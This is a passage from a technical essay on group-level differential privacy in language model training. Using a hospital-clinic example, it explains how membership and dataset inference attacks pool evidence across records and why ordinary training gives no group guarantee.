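where τ is the limit on the Rényi divergence of order α, for α > 1, and Pr[j] is the binomial probability that the batch contains j group records. The exponent has the same square that appears when k records all shift one noisy number. But with enough noise, batches with many group records are so unlikely that their terms add little.

They compared the two methods for groups of 16 to 256 records, with 500 steps, q = 0.03 and a group guarantee of ε = 4.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The standard conversion typically required more than ten times as much noise as the other method. But their lower bound shows that the noise must still grow in proportion to group size, which can badly damage a model's accuracy.

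They also trained small image classifiers with a group epsilon of 4. The two methods gave similar accuracy for groups of up to 16 records, but the new method was clearly better for groups of 32 or more. On one image dataset, the standard conversion added so much noise that a neural network was little more accurate than random guessing. These experiments did not include language models.

### VaultGemma beyond a single sequence

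VaultGemma's published guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The generic lemma turns it into the following limits for groups of sequences.

| Sequences in the group | Group epsilon | Slack | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 99.8% |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 | over 99.9% |
| 13 | 26 | 3.4 | no limit |

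Using the whole curve lowers the limit for three sequences to 94 percent, but the limit for four is 99 percent. Calculated this way, the published guarantee protects a single sequence well, a pair somewhat and larger groups hardly at all.

Accounting designed for DP-SGD would give much lower limits. The *VaultGemma* report lists 100,000 steps, an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, a noise multiplier of 0.614 and a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. If those tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences, each sequence has about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering a given batch and is used about four times in the whole run. The chance that no two of twelve sequences ever share a batch is then about 99 percent.

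When the group's sequences rarely meet, a normal approximation describes the combined evidence from T steps. Detecting the group is then about as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose centres are a distance

μ ≈ k · q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

apart. For twelve sequences, μ is about 0.56, and an attack with a 1 percent false-positive rate could succeed about 4 percent of the time. This is a rough estimate and not a proven guarantee. It depends on the assumed number of sequences, but even with a quarter fewer the limit would stay below 10 percent.

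So the lemma allows near-certain detection of twelve sequences mostly because of what it leaves out. Large enough groups do lose the protection, however. A book of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 sequences, for which the same formula gives a μ of about 4.6 and allows detection about 99 percent of the time.

A document's group size k depends on both its length and how many times the trainers sampled it. Before cutting the text into sequences, they sampled documents from their sources and could draw the same document up to seven times, although for most sources they drew it fewer than three times. Each repeat counts as a separate privacy unit, so a document of 10,000 tokens drawn seven times forms a group of about 70 sequences.

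When a short document shares a sequence with others, the guarantee for that sequence covers all of them. But this guarantee applies only to the data after packing. If removing one document would shift the boundaries of the sequences after it, many sequences would change, and k would be far larger than the document's length suggests.

### Two ways to protect one person's records

The same problem arises when all twelve notes come from one patient. To protect all of that patient's records together, a trainer can keep record-level DP-SGD, cap the number of records per person at k, and add enough noise to give any k records the desired guarantee. Alternatively, the trainer can clip per person. At each step, the trainer draws a random set of people, averages the gradients of each person's records, clips each average and adds noise. This makes the person the privacy unit, so the trainer does not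 need the group-privacy lemma.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 125-million-parameter model, on emails from the company Enron, treating each sender as one privacy unit. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Epsilon per sender | Record-level training with group accounting | Clipping per sender |
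|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |

On the first dataset, clipping per sender was slightly better than group accounting throughout, but the choice of method mattered far less than whether the model was trained privately. Without noise, both methods reached a perplexity below 20. On a second dataset, where each unit was a book and the records were summaries of it, the methods differed even less, and group accounting was slightly better at ε = 8.

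The cap on records is a drawback of group accounting. Half of the Enron senders contributed two emails or fewer, but one contributed 5,049. A cap of ten discards nearly everything from that sender, while a much higher cap would require more noise for everyone. A cap of five gave better results than two or ten at ε = 1, but ten was best at ε = 8 because the benefit of more varied data outweighed the added noise.

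Charles and colleagues ran a larger comparison with a 350-million-parameter model. They used 136 million posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, and 708,241 news articles from 8,759 websites, with each website as one unit. Both methods had the same computing budget. For record-level training, it worked well to cap each unit's records at the median number per unit, roughly 128 posts per user and 16 articles per website.

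On Stack Overflow, clipping per user did at least as well as clipping per record in every setting, and its advantage was largest with a small epsilon and a lot of compute. The analysis by Charles and colleagues suggests that this is because a user's records vary. Suppose a user has 16 gradients of length 1, all at right angles. Their average has length 1/4, so the trainer can clip at a lower threshold and add less noise. If all 16 point in the same direction, the average still has length 1. Charles and colleagues conjecture that in that case record-level sampling needs no more noise than per-user sampling, and often less, because it spreads a user's records over different batches.

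The news results are harder to interpret. The 2024 paper reports that clipping per website helped most with a large computing budget or a small epsilon. But *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025), a later account of the same research, lists stricter privacy on the news data as an exception where clipping per website was not the better method. The main news experiments also calculated privacy as if the data contained ten times as many websites as it did, so they are weak evidence about which method to choose for a small dataset with strict privacy. In both accounts, either method gave a better model than no fine-tuning.

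Neither method automatically protects the clinic. Jiang and colleagues point out that user-level privacy covers the records of any one user, while group privacy covers any set of records up to a given size. If the twelve notes describe twelve patients, the clinic is still a group of twelve units under a guarantee for each patient.

The hospital could clip per clinic instead, which would make each clinic one privacy unit, but hospitals have few clinics. The trainer divides the noise by the number of units in a batch. Charles and colleagues used batches of up to 4,096 users, while a hospital with 40 clinics could divide the noise by 40 at most, so the noise might overwhelm what the model learns from the notes.

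### Choosing the unit in reinforcement learning

Newer training methods again raise the question of which unit differential privacy protects. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model generates several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) applied differential privacy to this method, with eight answers per problem.

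If the trainer clipped each answer's gradient separately, one confidential problem could shift the sum by up to 8C. Protecting the problem would require either eight times the noise or the group-privacy lemma with k = 8. Zhao and colleagues use the same solution as clipping per person. They combine the eight answers into one gradient for the problem and clip it once, so the problem can shift the sum by at most C however many answers the model generates.

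A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ε = 8 for each problem kept 85 percent of the improvement from non-private training on one mathematics benchmark and 90 percent on another, but only 45 percent on a test of common-sense questions. On the first mathematics benchmark, using the noise level for ε = 1 lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. Strict guarantees for each problem can therefore come with little loss of accuracy, at least where the non-private gain is modest.

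Zhao and colleagues state that their guarantee covers each prompt, not each person, so someone who contributed twelve problems has only the weaker protection of a group of twelve. For data that could harm someone, they advise choosing a privacy unit that matches the people at risk. For the hospital, that unit could be the patient or the clinic, depending on whether the danger is exposing one patient's record or the clinic's participation. Their proof also requires the trainer to keep the run's random choices secret, so publishing recovery files that contain them would void the guarantee.

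### The dispute over large epsilons

Zhao and colleagues chose ε = 8 because researchers commonly report private fine-tuning at that level. But the worst-case limit at ε = 8 already allows near-certainty about a single record, and under the lemma ε doubles to 16 for two records. Critics can fairly object that such a guarantee doesn't protect individuals, let alone groups.

A single epsilon describes a training run poorly. An epsilon quoted with a tiny delta has to account for extremely rare outputs, while an attacker with a 1 percent false-positive rate relies on much more common ones. For a single VaultGemma sequence, ε = 2 allows a true-positive rate of up to 7.4 percent at that false-positive rate, but the normal approximation puts the limit at about 1.1 percent.

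The VaultGemma team also tested for memorised text by giving the model 50-token excerpts from about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50 tokens. They found no matches, even when they allowed small differences, whereas every non-private Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text. This is good evidence against verbatim copying, but a model can reveal that a group was in its training data without reproducing any of the group's text. The test also covered only a model trained with ε = 2, and Zhao and colleagues left attacks on their ε = 8 model to future work.

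Another defence of large epsilons relies on the weaker guarantee of Lowy and colleagues, which assumes that the attacker knows only a pool of possible records. The attacker's uncertainty about the other records acts as extra noise. This argument also has some force for the clinic, because an insurer with copies of twelve letters probably knows little about the hospital's other 99,988 notes.

But their guarantee averages over the training sets the attacker considers possible, so it can hide serious exposure. Lowy and colleagues show that for training sets of six records, an algorithm can score below 0.08 on their measure and still have no finite epsilon under ordinary differential privacy. An attacker who knows only the pool learns almost nothing from such an algorithm, but one who knows the other five records may sometimes learn with certainty whether the sixth was in the training set.

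The benefit also shrinks as the attacker learns more. Lowy and colleagues prove that their guarantee is equivalent to ordinary differential privacy in the extreme case, where the training set is a single record drawn from a pool of two. A hospital employee with access to the other 99,988 notes is in much the same position, because the employee has only to work out whether the clinic's twelve notes were included. The hospital needs the worst-case limit for the whole group to protect against that employee. The insurer is probably less likely to succeed, but no theorem from Lowy and colleagues quantifies this for a group whose records are all included or all left out. Once the hospital has released the model's weights, it cannot withdraw them if the insurer later obtains the rest of the data.

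## How attacks pool evidence across a group

The insurer has to combine weak evidence from each of the clinic's twelve letters to find out whether the hospital trained its model on them. An attack on the group scores every letter, averages the scores and compares the average with that of similar letters the hospital did not use.

### Scoring and averaging

A language model assigns a probability to every token of a text, given the tokens before it. Let L(x) be the average logarithm of those probabilities over a document x. The attacker computes L under the target model and under a reference model, and subtracts:

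s(x) = L_target(x) − L_reference(x).

A score of 0.02 means that the target model gives the document's tokens about 2 percent more probability, on average, than the reference model does.

The attacker averages s over the k documents in the group, then does the same for matched non-members, which are documents of the same kind, length and difficulty that the target model did not train on. The second average is necessary because the two models can differ for reasons unrelated to the group. If the hospital's other 99,988 notes improved its model's predictions of medical text, then medical letters from other hospitals will also score above zero.

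Averaging works because the effect of training stays the same size while the chance variation shrinks. Suppose training on a letter raises its score by 0.02 on average, and scores vary between letters with a standard deviation of 0.03. For one letter, the variation hides the effect. For the average of twelve letters, the standard deviation falls to 0.03/√12, or about 0.009, so the effect is more than twice the standard deviation.

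This calculation assumes that the twelve scores vary independently. If the clinic writes all its letters in an unusual style, that style may shift all twelve scores up or down together, and averaging does not remove a shared shift. When every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, k letters provide as much evidence as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, the clinic's twelve letters provide less evidence than six independent ones. Comparing them with non-member letters in the same style would help, because the scores of those letters would shift in the same way.

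### A training run decided by coin flips

Many tests of membership inference use members and non-members that were collected after training. The two sets often differ in date, style or difficulty, and an attack can succeed by detecting those differences. Banaei and colleagues avoided this problem in the OLMo 2 experiment described earlier, because a coin flip determined which document of each matched pair was included in the training data.

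The experiment used 7,814 pairs of documents, almost all of them real text. The two documents in a pair came from the same source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict before the experiment. The chosen documents replaced about 0.2 percent of the 12.2 million chunks of text in the 50-billion-token training stage. The reference was the Allen Institute's own run, which kept the original text in those positions.

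The main results come from 4,832 pairs of arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. The model trained once on one document from each pair. To check that these documents were new to the model, the researchers searched its earlier training data for shared passages of 40 words or more. The search could have missed paraphrases and shorter overlaps.

The inserted document scored higher than the document left out in 85.4 percent of pairs. Across all pairs, its score was higher by an average of 0.0221, so a single exposure made a document's tokens about 2.2 percent more probable. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.0309, which gives a standardised effect size (the average divided by the standard deviation) of 0.71.

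Even an effect this regular identifies few individual documents, so the attack caught only 3.8 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The researchers replaced roughly 0.2 percent of chunks. If 0.2 percent of the documents an attacker screens are members, more than 99 of every 100 documents flagged at that threshold would be non-members.

### From one pair to thirteen

The number of pairs a group test needs depends on the effect size, d. The test averages the differences over k pairs and divides by the standard error of that average. If training had no effect, the result would roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it would exceed 1.645 5 percent of the time. A test with a 5 percent false-positive rate therefore returns "in" when the result is above 1.645.

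If the documents were in the training data, the result centres on d · √k instead. The test's power is the chance that it then answers "in". For 80 percent power, the centre has to lie 0.842 above the threshold:

d · √k ≥ 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487, so k ≥ (2.487 / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3.

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 13. Banaei and colleagues checked the figure by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs from their data, and the test detected training in 81 percent of the draws.

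By the same formula, a group of twelve like the clinic's would have a 79 percent chance of detection at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, which is high for an accusation. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the chance of detection falls to about 55 percent, and raising it to 80 percent takes about 20 pairs. These rates describe random draws of documents from a single training run. The group-privacy lemma concerns repeated runs on fixed data, so the rates cannot be used directly in its inequalities.

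The researchers also pooled documents without keeping the pairs together. They drew m members and m non-members at random and compared the two average scores. The AUC rose from 0.767 for one document to 0.949 for ten and 0.990 for twenty.

The last two figures fit square-root growth. If the averages follow normal distributions, the AUC for m documents is Φ(c · √m) for some constant c. An AUC of 0.949 at ten documents means c is about 0.52, which gives 0.990 at twenty, the same as the measured value. For a single document, the same constant gives 0.70, below the measured 0.767, probably because individual scores do not follow a normal distribution.

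All these figures use the ideal reference model, which no real attacker has. An attacker can instead use the checkpoint from which the training stage began, which anyone can download, but the effect size then drops to 0.27. Because the number of pairs needed grows as 1/d², the test requires 87 pairs instead of 13. Pooling ten documents with this reference gives an AUC of only 0.771, about the same as one document with the ideal reference. A rerun of the same recipe with a different seed is nearly as good as the ideal reference and requires 14 pairs, but an attacker would need the exact training data to produce it.

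The insurer could probably get the public model that the hospital started from, which corresponds to the published checkpoint. With an effect size of 0.27, a test on twelve letters would detect them about 24 percent of the time at a 5 percent false-positive rate. The employee who has the other 99,988 notes could fine-tune a close reference model and test for the letters much more effectively.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its numbers apply to a group like the clinic's. The researchers flipped a coin for each pair separately, so the 13 pairs in a test were unrelated documents rather than records that entered the data together. They also added the group tests after fixing their original plan, so the figure of 13 comes from an exploratory analysis of one model. The effect itself is clear, since the average difference is 40 standard deviations from what chance alone would produce.

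### The kind of document matters more than its length

One exposure had a similar average effect on every kind of real text, between 0.018 and 0.026, but some kinds were much easier to detect because their scores varied less. StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, had an AUC of 0.962. With a threshold set for these posts alone, the attack detected 52 percent of members at a 1 percent false-positive rate. ArXiv papers had an AUC of 0.718, and the attack detected 5.5 percent of members. A clinic's letters may be closer to the posts in length and format, but the experiment included no clinical text.

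A longer document gives the attacker more tokens to average, which helps only up to a point. For arXiv papers, the AUC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with 4,096, but scoring the rest of the paper added almost nothing. By then, most of the remaining variation came from differences between papers, which the attacker can average out by scoring more papers but not by scoring more tokens from the same paper.

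Noise from individual tokens matters more in short texts. Banaei and colleagues reduced its effect by dividing each document's score by an estimate of its standard error, which gives less weight to noisy scores. This raised the effect size across all 4,832 pairs from 0.71 to 1.04, and seven pairs were then enough for 80 percent power.

### Different documents and repeated copies

The group-privacy lemma gives the same limit for eight different papers as for eight copies of one paper, because both are groups of eight records. An attacker can average eight separate scores if the papers are different. If they are copies, there is only one text to score, but the model has trained on it eight times.

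Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times and never put two copies in the same batch. The average effect grew in direct proportion to the number of copies, r (as r^1.00), but detection improved more slowly. The table compares the measured effect size with two simple predictions based on the value for one copy.

| Copies r | Average effect | Measured effect size | Square-root growth | Linear growth | Detected at 1% false positives |
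|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1.22 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 1.50 | 1.22 | 2.44 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 2.21 | 1.73 | 4.88 | 79% |

The effect size also grows with the square root of r when an attacker pools r different papers that the model saw once each. Eight copies of one paper are somewhat easier to detect than eight different papers, with effect sizes of 2.21 and 1.73, but the advantage is far smaller than linear growth would give.

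The measured effect size grows less than linearly because repetition affects some papers more than others. The average effect of eight copies was about seven times that of one copy, but the standard deviation of the differences nearly doubled. Growth is linear in the worst case for DP-SGD described earlier, where all the records push the model in the same direction and only the added noise hides them.

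The detection rates in the table are rough. There were only about 100 pairs at each repeated exposure level, so the threshold for a 1 percent false-positive rate depends on one or two documents. If 0.2 percent of the screened papers were members, only 13 percent of the flagged papers would be members, even at eight copies.

Records in real groups often fall between these two cases, as when a patient's letters repeat the same history with small changes. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model many times, with and without slightly different versions of the same news articles. Even when the exact article was absent, its near-duplicates could be detected with an AUC of 0.98. In their language-model experiments, adding the exact article made the signal stronger. A high score for one letter may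 therefore mean only that the model trained on a similar letter.

Without a close reference model, even text that appears many times in the training data can be hard to detect. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) used a public index to count how often sentences from six novels appeared in the training data of OLMo 2. An attack based only on how well OLMo 2 1B predicted each sentence had an AUC of 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 copies and 0.57 for 100 to 999. The AUC reached 0.83 only for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies, and the test included just twelve of them.

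The two studies measured different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict the steady growth in the insertion experiment. Nik Khah scored sentences of 10 to 16 words without a reference model, so differences in how predictable the sentences were could hide the effect of repetition. When Nik Khah compared the same sentences across OLMo 2 and another model family, Pythia, the family whose training data contained a sentence more often tended to predict it slightly better. For models of about 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was only about −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect relationship.

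### Detection after post-training

After this kind of training, companies usually turn a model into an assistant before releasing it, and that further training might erase the traces. Banaei and colleagues tested this by applying the Allen Institute's full post-training recipe to both their model and the reference. The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and continues with preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. It ends with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

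The last column of the table applies the formula for 80 percent power to each effect size.

| Stage completed | Average effect | Effect size | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.0221 | 0.71 | 0.767 | 13 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 0.65 | 0.731 | 15 |
| Preference training | 0.0199 | 0.58 | 0.708 | 19 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 0.55 | 0.697 | 21 |

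At the step that corresponds to the released assistant, 89 percent of the average effect remained. The effect size fell further than the average did because scores had become more variable, but a group of about 21 documents would still be detectable under the same favourable conditions.

Post-training also changed which documents provided the evidence. The correlation between a pair's difference before post-training and its difference at the end was only 0.32. The AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745 for StackExchange posts but rose slightly for arXiv papers, from 0.718 to 0.737. An attacker therefore cannot count on any particular document to remain detectable, but the average over a group is more stable.

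The reference model in this test had gone through the same post-training as the target. An outsider who has only a company's finished assistant would find it much harder to build such a reference model.

### Larger groups and weaker references

Researchers were pooling evidence across documents before the OLMo 2 experiment. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, proposed a test for an author who suspects that a model trained on their books. The author supplies published passages and comparable unpublished ones, such as rejected drafts. The test has four steps:

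1. Split both sets of passages into two halves, A and B.
2. Compute 52 different membership scores for every passage in half A.
3. Fit a linear model that learns which scores best separate the published passages from the unpublished ones.
4. Apply that model to half B and use a t-test to check whether the published passages look more like training data.

Step 3 is needed because some scores were useful on one kind of text and worse than guessing on another. Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models, which were trained on a public collection called the Pile. With 1,000 passages, the method detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile, and about 100 passages were enough for more than half of them. When both sets were unseen text, the test raised no false alarms, although its significance threshold of 0.1 would allow one in ten by chance.

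The method suits an author better than a small clinic, whose twelve notes are far too few to learn 52 weights from. The author still needs unpublished text from the same source, and *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that the source may no longer be available. A clinic that contributes all its notes also has none left for comparison.

In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to measure how detection improves with the amount of text. On arXiv papers and a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the AUC was 0.50 for a sentence, 0.53 for a passage that fits in the model's context window, 0.70 for a whole paper and 0.94 for a collection of 500 papers. Detection was barely above chance for collections of a few dozen papers.

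Pooling can strengthen a weak signal, but it cannot create one where single passages have none. Collections reached AUCs between 0.50 and 0.65 when the AUC for single passages was 0.51, and between 0.60 and 0.90 when it was 0.53. On GitHub code, where single passages gave no signal, collections of 500 documents stayed at chance. Results for some sources were also unstable. On posts from the forum Hacker News, the AUC averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.34 across repetitions.

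Puerto and colleagues needed hundreds of papers, while Banaei and colleagues needed about a dozen pairs. The biggest difference between the two set-ups is that only Banaei and colleagues used a reference model. The kind of training also matters. On a model fine-tuned to answer questions step by step, the attack by Puerto and colleagues had an AUC of 0.79 for one question and 0.99 for a set of 20. Fine-tuning data is usually much smaller than pre-training data, so each record can have more influence. The hospital also fine-tunes its model, so the question-answering result is more relevant to it than the arXiv results are.

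Later tests of dataset inference gave mixed results. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied three group-level methods to 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases. With about 2,000 documents from each of four parts of the Pile, the method of Maini and colleagues detected training in 12 of 16 cases. It raised no false alarms there, but it did on benchmarks whose training and test questions differed in style. A second method generates artificial comparison text, but its generator could not produce realistic text with so few documents. A third, CoDeC, checks whether showing the model other examples from a dataset helps it predict the next one. It gave high scores to both the training and test parts, so it detected a familiar kind of data but did not distinguish which part the model had seen.

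Methods that work on whole datasets have since improved. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) introduced one that does not need the model's token probabilities. Across 11 models, it detected 116 of the 129 datasets the models had trained on and wrongly flagged 9 of the 179 they had not. Six of those nine errors came from one collection of patents from 2025. CoDeC did almost as well in the same comparison, with 110 detections, but it needs token probabilities. Detecting a whole dataset is still much easier than detecting twelve notes.

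### Recognising a person from other texts

The attacks described so far all require copies of the suspected records. In user inference, the attacker has only other texts by the same person. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) observes that membership attacks generally assume the attacker holds at least some samples connected to the target, and this is true of user inference too.

Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) introduced this attack for large language models in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*. They averaged the log-likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned model and its original version over texts that the person had written but the model had not seen. A high average suggests that the model has learned that person's writing habits. They illustrate the danger with a model fine-tuned only on text from people with a rare disease, which is close to the clinic's case.

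They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on three datasets. The AUC was 0.88 for senders of Enron emails, 0.66 for news websites and 0.56 for users of the forum Reddit. Their analysis of a simplified case explains the order. If both models match their data perfectly, the average score is at most

α · χ²,

where α is the person's share of the training data and χ² measures how much the person's writing differs from everyone else's. The Enron dataset had only 136 senders, so each contributed a large share, and the names and signatures in their emails made them distinctive. The clinic's notes are only 0.012 percent of the hospital's data, so they would need to be very distinctive for this attack to work.

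In user inference, the number of texts the attacker has and the number of training records affect the result differently. On news articles, the AUC rose only from 0.62 with one text to 0.68 with 50. If the scores had behaved like independent evidence, 50 texts would have brought it close to 1. More texts give a better estimate of how well the model predicts one website's style, but they do not remove the differences between websites.

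The number of training records mattered more. Kandpal and colleagues created artificial users by inserting the same short phrase into all of a user's documents. The AUC was 0.77 when such a user contributed 100 news articles and near chance with five. The natural users in the three datasets all had at least 28 texts, so the artificial users provide the only direct evidence on very small groups. Five records may still be detectable, because the attacker had neither the training texts themselves nor a closely matched reference model. Banaei and colleagues found that a better reference model can cut the number of documents needed from 87 to 13.

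Kandpal and colleagues also trained on the Enron emails with differential privacy for each email. At ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the group-privacy lemma gives no limit for groups of eight or more emails. The median sender had 279, so most senders had no guarantee from the lemma, but the attack's AUC still fell from 0.88 to 0.647. Even at ε = 32, it was only 0.679.

This shows that noise meant to protect single records can also make a large group harder to detect. Part of the drop may reflect poorer learning, because the private models were noticeably worse at predicting new emails. The protection did not extend to the attack's most confident identifications. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the attack identified 8.8 percent of senders in the model trained with ε = 2, compared with 4.4 percent in the model trained without differential privacy. The dataset had only 136 senders, so that difference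 amounts to a few people.

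## Why ordinary training does not inherit the bound

Attacks on single documents often do little better than guessing, even when the trainer used no differential privacy. It is tempting to conclude that each of the clinic's notes has a small epsilon in practice, multiply that epsilon by twelve, and treat the result as a limit on detecting the clinic. This argument needs four premises:

1. A finite epsilon limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome.
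2. The same limit holds at every step from D₀, which contains all of the clinic's notes, to D₁₂, which contains none.
3. The probabilities come from random choices that the attacker does not know.
4. Removing the group's records removes everything in the training data that identifies the group.

If all four conditions hold, no attack can detect a group of k records better than kε allows. Ordinary training does not provide a finite ε. DP-SGD provides one that holds for every dataset, and its noise hides the group as long as the trainer keeps the random choices secret. Other people's notes in the data may still identify the group.

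### A measured epsilon is not a limit

Without per-record clipping, a record whose gradient is 5,000 times as long as a typical one contributes 5,000 times as much to the weight update. Under the Gaussian rule of Dong and colleagues, μ is the largest effect one record can have, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Ordinary training has no known limit on that effect and adds no noise, so the rule gives no finite μ.

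*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) points out that clipping without noise provides no formal privacy and leaves the theoretical epsilon infinite. It also cites a heuristic argument that ordinary stochastic gradient descent has a finite epsilon, but the values are large, such as 13.01. For a group of twelve notes, that would become about 156, which rules out practically nothing.

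Jagielski and colleagues measure a lower bound on epsilon. They train a model many times with k planted records and many times without them, count how often a test reports the planted records in each case, and use the group-privacy lemma to turn the two rates into the bound. Because it is only a lower bound, multiplying it by twelve does not give an upper bound for a group of twelve.

One of their experiments shows how badly the multiplication can fail. They trained image classifiers with clipping but no noise, and used a standard attack that plants images with a small pattern to teach the model a wrong label. The measured epsilon was at most 0.11, and multiplying that by twelve gives 1.32. If 1.32 were a guarantee, an attack with a 1 percent false-positive rate would have a true-positive rate of at most 3.7 percent. But there was no such guarantee, because training without noise made the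 theoretical epsilon infinite.

The measured value also depends on the attack and on how many models the researchers train. Jagielski and colleagues designed a stronger attack that pushes the model in the direction where its weights vary least from run to run. For some common DP-SGD settings, it raised the measured epsilon about tenfold over earlier methods. With 500 runs on each dataset and 99 percent confidence, even a perfectly accurate attack on a single record can show only that epsilon is at least 4.54.

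### A sentence that takes ten copies to learn

Even a true limit on the effect of removing one note from the hospital's actual dataset would not limit the effect of removing all twelve of the clinic's notes. Suppose all twelve contain the same sentence about an experimental drug, which appears nowhere else. The model learns to complete the sentence if the training data contains it at least ten times, and otherwise never completes it. Removing any one note leaves eleven copies, so the model still completes the sentence, but it no longer does if all twelve are removed.

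A model trained on all twelve notes completes the sentence. If an auditor removes one note and retrains, the model still completes it, because eleven copies remain. If the auditor instead starts from the dataset without the clinic's notes and adds one, the model fails to complete the sentence both before and after. Neither test shows an effect, but an auditor who compares the model trained on all twelve notes with the model trained on none can tell them apart perfectly.

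The whole difference arises when the number of the clinic's notes drops from ten to nine. To find it, the auditor would have to train one model on a dataset with ten of the notes and another on a dataset with nine, and the hospital would never assemble those datasets. A test that removes one record from the real dataset covers only the first of the twelve steps from D₀ to D₁₂.

Differential privacy rules out such a jump because its guarantee also applies between datasets with nine and ten of the notes. If the hospital's training had an epsilon of 0.1 for each note (and δ = 0), a model that always completed the sentence after training on all twelve notes would have to complete it at least 30 percent of the time after training on none of them. This minimum is e^(−1.2), which comes from applying the lemma in the other direction.

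### How small increases add up to a sudden change

Real models learn gradually from repeated copies of a text, rather than all at once at the tenth copy. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average log-probability of a paper's tokens rose in proportion to the number of copies. But this steady growth can still look like a threshold to someone who sees only the model's output.

The probability that a model generates a particular text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the text has n tokens with an average log-probability of L, the product is e^(nL). Suppose that each copy in the training data raises L by a. After r copies, the chance of generating the text is

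P_r = P₀ · e^(n·a·r),

where P₀ is the chance without any copies. Growth that is linear in the log-probability is exponential in the chance of generating the text, and a longer text has a larger exponent.

If each copy of a 50-token sentence raises the average log-probability per token by 0.02, it multiplies the chance that the model produces the sentence by e, or about 2.7. Suppose the sentence is so formulaic that the model would produce it once in a million attempts without having seen it, and an outsider reads 100 of the model's outputs.

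| Copies in the training data | Rise in average log-probability | Chance in one attempt | Chance of appearing in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.0003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.04% | 4% |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.8% | 56% |
| 11 | 0.22 | 6% | 99.8% |
| 12 | 0.24 | 16% | over 99.9% |

Removing one of the twelve copies lowers the outsider's chance of seeing the sentence by about 0.2 percentage points. Adding one copy to a dataset with none raises it by about 0.02 points. Removing all twelve lowers the chance from near certainty to one in ten thousand. So the drug example can arise under an ordinary learning rule if each copy has a small, steady effect and the observer sees text instead of probabilities.

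Each copy multiplies the chance by the same factor, just as each record can multiply a probability by e^ε in the group-privacy lemma. Differential privacy provably limits that factor. In ordinary training, it depends on the learning rate, the text and the rest of the data, and the next copy can have a larger effect than the last.

Most text is far less predictable than this sentence. A 50-token passage with an average log-probability of −2 per token has a probability of e^(−100), and training on twelve copies raises it only to e^(−88). Nobody would ever see the model produce the passage, but an attacker who can read the token probabilities could still measure the rise of 0.24 in the average log-probability.

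### What repetition does in real models

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel gave evidence that the rate at which a model generates a training passage grows much faster than the passage's number of copies. They generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and searched it for passages from the training data. A passage that appeared ten times in the training data turned up about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

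This ratio is consistent with exponential growth in which each extra copy multiplies the chance by about 2.15, but also with growth proportional to the cube of the number of copies. The comparison is also observational, and passages that appear many times on the web, such as licences and advertisements, may be easier to learn for other reasons.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) removed that problem by choosing at random how many times each text entered the training data. The table gives the AUC of a simple attack on the paper's largest model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. The attack uses only how well the model predicts a text.

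| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

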